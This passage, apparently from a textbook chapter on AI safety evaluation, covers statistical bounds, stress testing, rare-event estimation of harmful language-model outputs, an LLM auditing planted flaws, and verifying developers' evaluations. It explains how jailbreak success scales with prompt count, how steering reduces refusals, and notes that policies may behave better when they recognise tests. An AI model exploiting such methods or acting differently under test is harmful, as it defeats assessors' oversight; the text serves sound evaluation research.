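Vendors often retrain a policy that fails the test and submit it again. Each submission is another chance to pass by luck, just as discarding a bad series of trials and running a new one would be. If the test wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The vendor has done nothing improper, since each version is a new policy, but the assessor should report the number of attempts and make the test stricter to allow for them.

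Checking a single test's results repeatedly causes the same problem. GS and colleagues suggest that instead of always running 10,000 episodes, assessors could start with a small number and continue only while a pass remains possible. This would save a lot of time, but the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the number of episodes does not depend on the results.

An assessor might use a sample-size table as a stopping rule, checking after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes and stopping as soon as the policy has few enough failures to pass. A policy that fails 5% of the time would then pass at one of these four checks about 20% of the time, twice the intended 10%. More checks would raise that figure further.

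Planned checks are fine if the assessor divides the permitted error among them beforehand. For example, allowing a 2.5% error at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and half the previous amount at each later check keeps the total from exceeding 5%. For a failure limit of 1%, a clean first check then takes 368 trials instead of 299, but the assessor can continue testing if there is a failure.

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets an assessor decide after each trial whether to accept the policy, reject it or keep testing. The assessor chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, because a failure is ten times as likely under 1% as under 0.1%. Each success subtracts 0.00905, because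 a success is slightly less likely under 1%. The assessor accepts the policy if the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it if the score rises to 2.94. These thresholds keep the chance of wrongly accepting a policy and the chance of wrongly rejecting one each near 5%.

With no failures, the policy passes after 326 trials. A single failure delays the pass until trial 581, and a second failure within the first 185 trials rejects the policy. The test is therefore quick for very good and very bad policies. It may take much longer for a policy in between, such as one with a failure probability of 0.4%, and Wald's rule gives no guarantee about the verdict for such a policy.

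Vincent and colleagues point to *confidence sequences* for testers who want to decide during a test when to stop. A confidence sequence gives a limit after every trial, and all of these limits hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. Testers can therefore stop after any trial, for any reason, but the limits are somewhat wider than those from a test with a fixed number of trials.

### What the calculation takes for granted

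All of these bounds depend on assumptions that the test results alone cannot confirm.

The trials must be independent, which is easy to arrange in a simulator that starts afresh for each episode but harder with language models. Suppose an assessor writes 100 question templates and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and numbers. If all versions of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 questions provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. A clean run then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3%, not 0.1%. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it 3,000 times counts as one trial.

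The assessor must also draw test inputs in the proportions expected in use. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most ten times the failure probability under the test mix. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit therefore rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. But if some kind of input never appears in the tests, no such multiplier exists. The assessor then knows nothing about how the policy handles that input and can only bound how often it occurs.

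Simulated runs may also end differently from real ones. If the outcome would differ in 1% of cases, 10,000 clean simulated runs support a limit of 1.03% on the real-world failure rate. Ten million runs would lower that limit to just over 1%, but no number of runs could bring it below 1%. The difference between simulation and reality can be much larger than this, as the four-legged robot's failures with noisy sensors suggest. Vincent and colleagues avoid the problem by testing physical robots, which is slow, so they work hard to get by with few trials.

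Finally, the bound does not hold if the policy or the way people use it changes, or if the policy recognises tests and behaves better in them.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers worried about needing ever more trials long before anyone tested neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the equipment.

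They then examined three possible ways round the problem.

One approach was to use the history of repairs. A program fails less often as engineers remove bugs, and a *reliability growth model* extends that trend into the future. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the aviation requirement is about three failures in $10^{15}$ inputs, which the program would reach after 23 repairs if it followed the fitted line. The 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even this estimate assumes that the line stays straight across twelve orders of magnitude with no data.

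Another way was redundancy, where three teams each write a version of the program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could check the one-in-a-million figure for each version and calculate how often two would fail together.

Different versions of a program may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. A clean test also can't establish independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester would most likely not see it happen in 100 years of running the system.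 The same objection applies to a vendor who lets three neural networks vote, especially if all three were trained on the same data.

The third way works only for systems that make decisions slowly in service but can be run quickly in tests, so that testers can pack a long period of service into a short test. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at ten tests a second, a system with one input a day would need about 16 months of testing, and one with a single input a month would need 16 days. Flight controllers take ten or more inputs a second, so the method doesn't help with them. It could help with an AI model that approves loans or reads scans, if somebody knows the right answer for each of the hundreds of millions of test cases. If the assessor controls the simulator, rare-event methods can reduce the number of runs needed by pushing the simulation towards failures and then correcting for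 having done so.

Later writers on software reliability reached similar conclusions. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for software at its highest safety level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

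Random testing is still useful for AI policies. Many of them don't have to meet requirements as strict as aviation's, and a few thousand trials can show whether a chatbot gets 1% of fees wrong. Butler and Finelli's results apply when a vendor claims failure rates of one in a billion and offers only test runs as evidence.

### How far a self-driving car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles of test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula as for any clean run, solved for the number of trials:

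$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence and $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a death. To reach 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015, with no deaths. At 95% confidence, this record was still consistent with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

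The 275 million miles are also a best case, since that figure applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the Clopper-Pearson calculation requires about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than show that it is below a limit, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are safer than human drivers, 96 deaths would take even longer to occur.

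Less serious crashes are much easier to study because they happen more often. Human driving led to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a driving policy's injury rate is no higher.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting cars on sale, and would need other methods as well. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that, as a result, nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. A bad crash involving immature technology could then turn the public against all such cars. But *The Enemy of Good* estimates that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many avoidable deaths, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime.

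In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini left open whether the RAND team had decided on its conclusion about mileage before choosing its numbers. He still thought the conclusion was right, as long as accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor how people use it changes. An assessor with other evidence, such as a proof about the braking software, might not need as many miles.

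By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the figure RAND had calculated ten years earlier. It covered those miles while carrying passengers rather than in trials before launch, much as one would expect from Kalra and Paddock's argument.

These miles are plenty for judging serious crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Even the upper 95% limit for three crashes is less than a seventh of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a study by an insurance industry institute also found fewer crashes overall, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

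There is still little evidence on deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, which gives it enough events to analyse but leaves the death rate itself uncertain.

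The comparison also depends on where the human drivers were driving. Waymo counts only human crashes on the types of road its taxis use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. This matches the two groups carefully, but it also limits the result to those roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A regulator considering whether to allow the same cars on unmapped country roads would need new evidence, because the 271 million miles include no driving on such roads.

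## Searching for failures by queries alone

Random testing finds rare failures slowly because most runs test situations that the policy handles easily. An assessor with only query access can often find a failure much sooner by using each result to choose the next test.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for such a search. In the survey, a *disturbance* is anything the surroundings do to the system, such as a sensor error, a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road. In the table, $x$ is a whole sequence of disturbances and $p(x)$ is its probability when the system is in use.

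| Task | What the assessor looks for | Example for the antenna controller |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any $x$ that makes the policy fail | One day of loads and sensor errors that leaves a village without reception |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ | The most ordinary day on which this happens |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all failing $x$ | The share of days on which this happens |

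The answer to one task can be a poor guide to another. Suppose one failing scenario has a probability of one in 1,000 and 10,000 other failing scenarios each have a probability of one in a million. Fixing the most likely failure would remove only about 9% of the risk. Falsification does not require knowing $p(x)$, but the other two tasks do. For those tasks, $p(x)$ has to come from experts or past data, and errors in it carry over into the result.

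*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on checking autonomous systems, covers falsification and failure probability estimation before formal methods, because the first two need only samples of the system's behavior.

### Optimisation over scenarios

A search works best if the assessor can measure how close each run came to failing. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example, in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the two distances, the *robustness* of a run is

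$$\min_t\ \max\big(d_h(t)-500,\ d_v(t)-100\big)$$

If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the robustness is 300. With the same vertical separation, the robustness is 30 at 530 feet horizontally and −10 at 450 feet, which is a failure.

An optimiser changes the scenario a little, runs it again and keeps the change if the robustness falls. *Simulated annealing* sometimes also keeps a change that raises the robustness, so that the search can escape a local minimum. It accepts an increase of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where the tester chooses $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, it keeps a 10-foot increase 37% of the time. Evolutionary algorithms combine parts of the most dangerous scenarios found so far.

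Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the earlier runs and uses it to choose the next one. This helps most when each simulation is slow. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate both to find failures and to estimate how probable they are.

Whether an optimiser finds the hidden spike in the toy antenna controller can depend on luck. The controller's tilt jumps to about 5 degrees when the load is near 0.73 and otherwise never exceeds 0.3. An optimiser that starts at a load of 0.8 follows the increasing tilt to a load of 1 and stops at 0.3 degrees. One that starts at 0.2 measures no tilt and has no slope to follow. One that starts at 0.5 and moves up in steps of 0.01 reaches the spike. Testers therefore restart the search from many places, which helps much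 less with narrow dangerous regions than with wide ones.

Long scenarios are harder still. With ten possible sensor errors at each of 50 moments, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences. Path-planning methods build a tree of partial runs and extend the promising branches instead of starting again each time. These methods usually require the assessor to read the state of the simulated world and return to it later. This takes access to the simulator but not to the policy's internals, so an assessor who built the simulator can use them on a completely opaque policy.

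A vendor will often object that the failing scenario could never happen. If a simulated pedestrian jumps in front of a car from behind a wall, perhaps no driver could have stopped. Some testers penalise scenarios where simulated road users break traffic laws. Without such limits, the search tends to leave the operating domain, and failures outside it are irrelevant to the claim.

### Adaptive stress testing

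*Adaptive stress testing* meets the vendor's objection by looking for the likeliest failure. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), which draws on the textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues, uses two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that tries to keep them apart. A series of errors in what the controller observes can mislead it into a collision. The search chooses these errors one step at a time and receives a reward after each step. Written as a reward, the rule that Corso and colleagues give is

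$$r(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure}\\ -\lambda & \text{if time runs out without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world and $\lambda$ is a penalty. The sum of the logarithms of probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the total reward of a failing run is the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of errors, and the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely failure.

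Suppose the observation errors follow a bell curve and each error of $z$ standard deviations carries a penalty of $z^2/2$. One error of six standard deviations causes a collision, with a penalty of 18. Nine errors of 1.5 standard deviations, all in the same direction, also cause a collision, with a total penalty of about 10.1. The run with nine modest errors is about 2,600 times as likely, and a vendor will find it much harder to dismiss.

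The size of the penalty must be chosen carefully. If $\lambda$ were 5 in this example, the search would do best by making no errors and incurring the penalty, so it would report no failure even though failures exist.

Testers can run the search with reinforcement learning or with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which keeps a tree of the sequences tried so far and uses most of its runs on the best branches. Corso and colleagues describe a version of the search that never reads the simulator's state. It chooses the next disturbance from the starting conditions and the disturbances so far, so it also works with a vendor's simulator whose state testers can't see. Reinforcement learning can need a great many runs, and its training sometimes fails. The search may also settle on the likeliest failure it has found and miss a likelier one.

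### Importance sampling

To estimate the failure probability, the assessor draws $N$ scenarios from a *proposal distribution* $q$, in which dangerous scenarios are more common than in $p$, and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]$$

The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the antenna controller's load sensor breaks in one hour out of 10,000, and the controller fails in 20% of those hours and in no others. The true failure probability is 2 in 100,000. The assessor breaks the sensor in half of the simulated hours, which makes the fault 5,000 times as common as in service, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 have the fault and about 100 fail. The estimate is $100/(5{,}000\times 1{,}000)$, or 2 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 9.5%.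 Random testing would need about 5.6 million runs to be as accurate.

The controller may also have a failure that the assessor doesn't know about. If a nearby stadium empties in one hour out of 1,000 and the controller fails in 10% of those hours, the true failure probability rises to 12 in 100,000. The other half of the assessor's runs follow the usual mix of hours, but those 500 runs have only about a 5% chance of including a stadium failure. In the other 95% of cases, the assessor again reports about 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true figure, with the same reassuring error margin. If a stadium failure does turn up, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate to roughly 200 in 100,000, 17 times too high. The method is unbiased, since its estimates average out to the true probability over many repetitions, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

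Corso and colleagues advise testers to watch for large weights or a small *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information. In the stadium example, the effective sample size is about 500 out of 1,000, which is too large to alert testers. Combining the weighted runs with ordinary random tests is a better precaution, since about 30,000 random hours would include at least one stadium failure 95% of the time.

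The ideal proposal would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to their probability in use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one run would be enough to estimate it. But the assessor would already have to know that probability to build the proposal, so practical methods approximate the proposal in stages. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of scenarios, fits a new proposal to the most dangerous 1% to 20% of them, and repeats until failures are common.

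*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. The assessor runs 1,000 scenarios, keeps the 100 that came closest to failure, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies at random without letting any become safer than the safest of the 100. If the 100 scenarios kept in the sixth round are all failures, the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, after perhaps tens of thousands of runs. Like optimisation, this method depends on a score that falls gradually as failure approaches.

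Half-trained versions of the policy are another source of proposals. They fail more often than the final policy but in related ways, so their failures show where to look. The assessor can get these versions only from the training record.

### Rare answers from language models

In a simulator, the assessor controls the chance events and can compute $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. A language model adds its own randomness when it samples each word, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. To weight such an answer, the assessor needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

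Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its top answer, a judge model marked the answer as harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When Llama gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, the judge marked at least one as harmful for 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

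Those figures depend heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions, even if the model never misbehaved. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that on Olmo's refusals, but they could be more common on another model's.

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model. They made the copy by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations so that it refuses less often. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But only an assessor with the weights can build such a copy.

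In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through many answers, copy the beginnings that look likely to turn harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust each answer's statistical weight so that the estimate stays unbiased. In one test on a small story-writing model, about one story in 80,000 was toxic. When only an outside toxicity score guided the copying, the method would have needed about 2.6 times as many stories as plain sampling, so an assessor who could only query the model would have done better with plain sampling in this test. When the model's internal activations guided the early stages, the best version needed fewer than half as many stories as plain sampling.

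Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the stadium problem in a real experiment. They tuned two importance-sampling methods to one definition of a toxic story, then reused the sampled stories to estimate the frequency of toxic stories under a looser definition. Both estimates were about 60% too low, because the methods' proposals had rarely produced stories that were toxic only under the looser definition. An assessor who changes the definition of failure after testing may have to draw new samples.

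Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test instead. They measure each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

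where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose an assessor tries 1,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, which is roughly what the best of 100 prompts would reach, and the best one reaches $10^{-4}$. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. If this continues, the exponent falls to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts should then work about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the best of the first 1,000.

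Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments used the model's output probabilities, which requires grey-box access. A smaller experiment used only sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 questions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

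An assessor can use these forecasts to decide whether a model needs more testing before release. They are too rough to certify a model, because a tenfold error can turn a fail into a pass, and the method gives no margin of error. The method also assumes that questions in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers change their prompts once they learn what works.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

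All the methods so far require the assessor to define failure in advance. An assessor could instead have an AI auditor query the policy and report whatever looks wrong. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this on models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. Liu and Yang planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what the auditor should find.

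Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model uses 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict either death within six months or a combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds built from decision trees. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models, for a total of 32 models.

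One copy predicted too low a risk for a particular group, such as women with a certain loss of vision. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The last had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The models express risk as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't. The group flaws and the steps shifted the log-odds by 1.0, enough to turn a risk of 20% into about 8% or 40%.

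The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its only access to a model was through short programs it wrote to send in invented patients and read the predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. They also checked the auditor's commands afterwards and found no attempt in these audits to look inside a model.

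GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws.

The auditor also wrote a formula for each model. On average, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler formula. Access to the weights of two networks hardly changed the formulas' accuracy. But the formulas typically had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in.

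The auditor reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the preset check. To pass, a reported step or group effect had to appear in the model's average behaviour with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
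| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. Of the 412 small effects, 409 were steps in the models built from decision trees. A decision tree splits patients at cut points, such as an age of 70, and gives everyone on the same side the same value. A model that adds up many trees therefore changes in steps where a smoother model would follow a curve, and the auditor reported these steps. Their median size was 0.15, which raises a risk of 20% to 22.5%.

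Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports only after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for the small effects. One in eight of these was below 0.05, too small for any clinician to care about. The 164 reports with no underlying effect are more troubling, because a vendor would have to answer each one.

In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the auditor listed the planted flaw first. This order is of limited use for sorting reports, because an assessor doesn't know beforehand whether a model has a serious flaw. In 21 of 24 audits of clean models, the auditor still listed at least one problem. The first one listed passed the check in six of those audits, and in 11 there was no trace of it in the model. Liu and Yang suggest a more practical approach, in which the auditor proposes problems and a program checks each one on the model before a person reads it.

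The high success rate also depends on the instructions. The prompt never mentioned planted flaws, but it defined and asked for exactly the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted: a group with the wrong risk, an effect in the wrong direction and an abrupt step. The auditor therefore knew which comparisons to make.

The script had an even greater advantage, since the people who wrote it knew the kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. It searched for groups containing 2% to 50% of patients, so it would have missed an error confined to a group of 1%. The main advantage of an AI auditor would be that it might notice a kind of problem no script covers, but the experiment didn't test this.

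Liu and Yang also asked the auditor for relationships that a doctor would not expect. The auditor listed 601 in the clean models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Many were probably noise that the models had learned, so the auditor could describe a model accurately and still be wrong about patients.

### When the search finds nothing

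One failure within the operating domain refutes the claim that a policy never fails there, and the vendor can confirm it by rerunning the scenario. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. If the vendor says that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of hours, a single bad hour is consistent with that, so the assessor has to show that such hours are common enough to contradict the claim. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

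A search that finds no failure supports much less. The bounds for random testing do not apply, because an optimiser chooses each scenario based on earlier results. So 10,000 failure-free scenarios from an optimiser do not establish the 0.03% upper limit on the failure rate that 10,000 random ones would. The optimiser may have tested only regions where the policy does not fail and missed failures elsewhere.

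Rare-event estimators can fail in the same way. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through input texts often found none that triggered the rarest outputs, so they estimated the probability of those outputs as zero.

Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe if they find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, and describe ways to measure how evenly the tests fill that space. But evenly spread tests can still miss a failure, as eleven evenly spaced queries to the toy controller miss the spike. The assessor could use those queries to rule out the spike only if they knew that the tilt could never change faster than 14 degrees per unit of load, because then it could not rise from 0.3 to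 1 degree and fall back between two queries. The spike rises at 500 degrees per unit, and queries alone can't establish a limit on how fast the tilt can change.

With a probability model, a search that finds no failures is informative, but only about the situations it covered. Suppose the 1,000 weighted runs of the antenna controller had produced no failures. The 500 hours with a broken sensor would show, at 95% confidence, that the controller fails in at most 0.6% of such hours. Since the sensor is broken in only one hour out of 10,000, failures with a broken sensor would occur in at most six hours out of ten million. Random testing would need five million hours without a failure to establish the same limit. The other 500 runs would limit the failure rate in all remaining hours only to 0.6%, which is 60 times the actual rate of stadium failures in those hours.

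## Checking the developer's own evaluation at lower cost

Developers often test a model on far more cases than an outside assessor can. The assessor could use those results if there were a way to check them without repeating all the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer runs the large evaluation and the assessor, who doesn't trust the developer, rechecks a small random part of it.

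The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with few resources questions a powerful but untrusted prover. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began applying this approach to supervised machine learning in 2021.

### Rechecking a random few results

Suppose a developer claims that its medical chatbot answers 60% of patients' questions correctly, and that only a doctor can grade an answer. In the simplest version of the protocol:

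1. The assessor draws 10,000 questions at random from those that patients ask, and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the chatbot on all of them, pays doctors to grade the answers, and returns 10,000 results, each a pass or a fail.
3. The assessor checks that the average of these results is close to 60%.
4. The assessor picks 300 of the questions at random, puts them to the chatbot, asks another doctor to grade the answers, and rejects the claim if any grade differs from the developer's.

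Suppose for now that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question and that the doctors always agree. If the chatbot passed on 59% of the questions and the developer reports 60%, at least 100 of the 10,000 results must be false, because each false result moves the average by one ten-thousandth. Each recheck then has at least a 1% chance of finding a false result, and the chance that 300 rechecks miss them all is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. This is the same calculation as for a clean run of random tests, with false results in place of failures.

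To estimate the 60% to within one percentage point without the developer's help, the assessor would need about 9,200 graded answers. At five minutes per answer, that is about 770 hours of a doctor's time, compared with 25 hours for the 300 rechecks.

The developer has to hand over all 10,000 results before learning which 300 the assessor will recheck. Otherwise it could report those 300 honestly and lie about the rest.

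The 300 rechecks limit only the error from the developer's misreporting. The 10,000 questions may happen to be easier than patients' questions in general, which could move the average by another point. An assessor who wants to keep the total error below one point can allow half a point for each source of error. The developer then has to grade about 37,000 answers and the assessor about 600.

| Error in the average | Rechecks that find a misreport of this size 95% of the time | Evaluations that estimate an average near 50% this closely |
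|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 59 | 385 |
| 1 point | 299 | 9,604 |
| 0.1 points | 2,995 | about 960,000 |

The saving is much smaller for rare failures. If the developer claims that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of answers, the assessor can estimate that rate to within one percentage point by grading about 1,100 answers. If the developer claims that it never does, 299 tests without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1%, and the developer's results don't reduce the number of tests needed. The protocol is therefore most useful for mid-range averages such as accuracy.

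The method also works for comparisons between groups. Couteau and colleagues break a claim that two groups have similar error rates into four shares, two for each group. These are the share of all records that belong to the group and the share that belong to it and contain an error. If a group makes up 5% of the records, misstating its error rate by one percentage point changes the second share by only 0.05 points, and detecting that takes about 6,000 rechecks. Drawing a separate sample from the group, where that is possible, takes fewer rechecks.

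### How the two costs grow

Couteau and colleagues require the assessor to accept a claim that is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the true average and reject one that is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. Either verdict is allowed in between. They prove that the number of evaluations needs to grow only as $1/g^2$ for the developer and $1/g$ for the assessor, where $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$ is the *tolerance gap*. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the developer's evaluations but only doubles the assessor's rechecks. The guarantee holds even if a dishonest developer has unlimited computing power and knows the correct result for every possible question.

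In the protocol they analyse, the assessor draws

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{g^2}\right\rceil$$

questions, and the chance of either kind of wrong verdict is at most $2\delta$. For a gap of one point and $\delta=5\%$, that comes to about 295,000 questions. The formula is cautious, since it has to hold for every average and every strategy of the developer.

The rechecks save the assessor from grading most of the answers, but not from collecting the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that if the averages to be told apart lie between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the assessor has to draw at least

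$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-4\delta)^2}{2g^2}$$

fresh samples, however many messages the two sides exchange. To see why, suppose the developer reports every result on the assessor's questions truthfully but misstates how hard patients' questions are in general. The rechecks will find nothing wrong. Only a large enough sample of real questions can show that the claim is false.

For averages between 30% and 70%, with the same gap and $\delta$, this minimum is 672, far below 295,000. The two formulas therefore don't determine the exact number of questions needed, but in both, the number quadruples when the gap halves. This increase matters little if an assessor can easily copy questions from a log, but if each patient must consent, collecting the questions may take more effort than grading the answers.

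The assessor can avoid collecting test questions by using a public program that generates them from random numbers, and it then has to generate only the questions it rechecks. The parties first fix the model, the program and the grading rules, and then let a future lottery draw determine the random numbers, so the developer can't pick easy questions or tune the model to them. After the developer has evaluated the model once, any number of auditors can check the same results, each with a few hundred rechecks of their own. Covering 20 criteria instead of one takes only about twice as many questions, although each criterion may need its own grading.

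### When the two sides grade differently

Real doctors disagree, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied. Suppose the developer's doctors and the assessor's doctors disagree on 2% of answers. About 2% of an honest developer's results will fail the recheck. If a developer overstates the chatbot's accuracy by ten points, at least 8% will fail, because the disagreement can offset at most two of those points. If the assessor rechecks 150 results and accepts up to six mismatches, the honest developer will fail about 3% of the time and the dishonest one will pass about 4% of the time.

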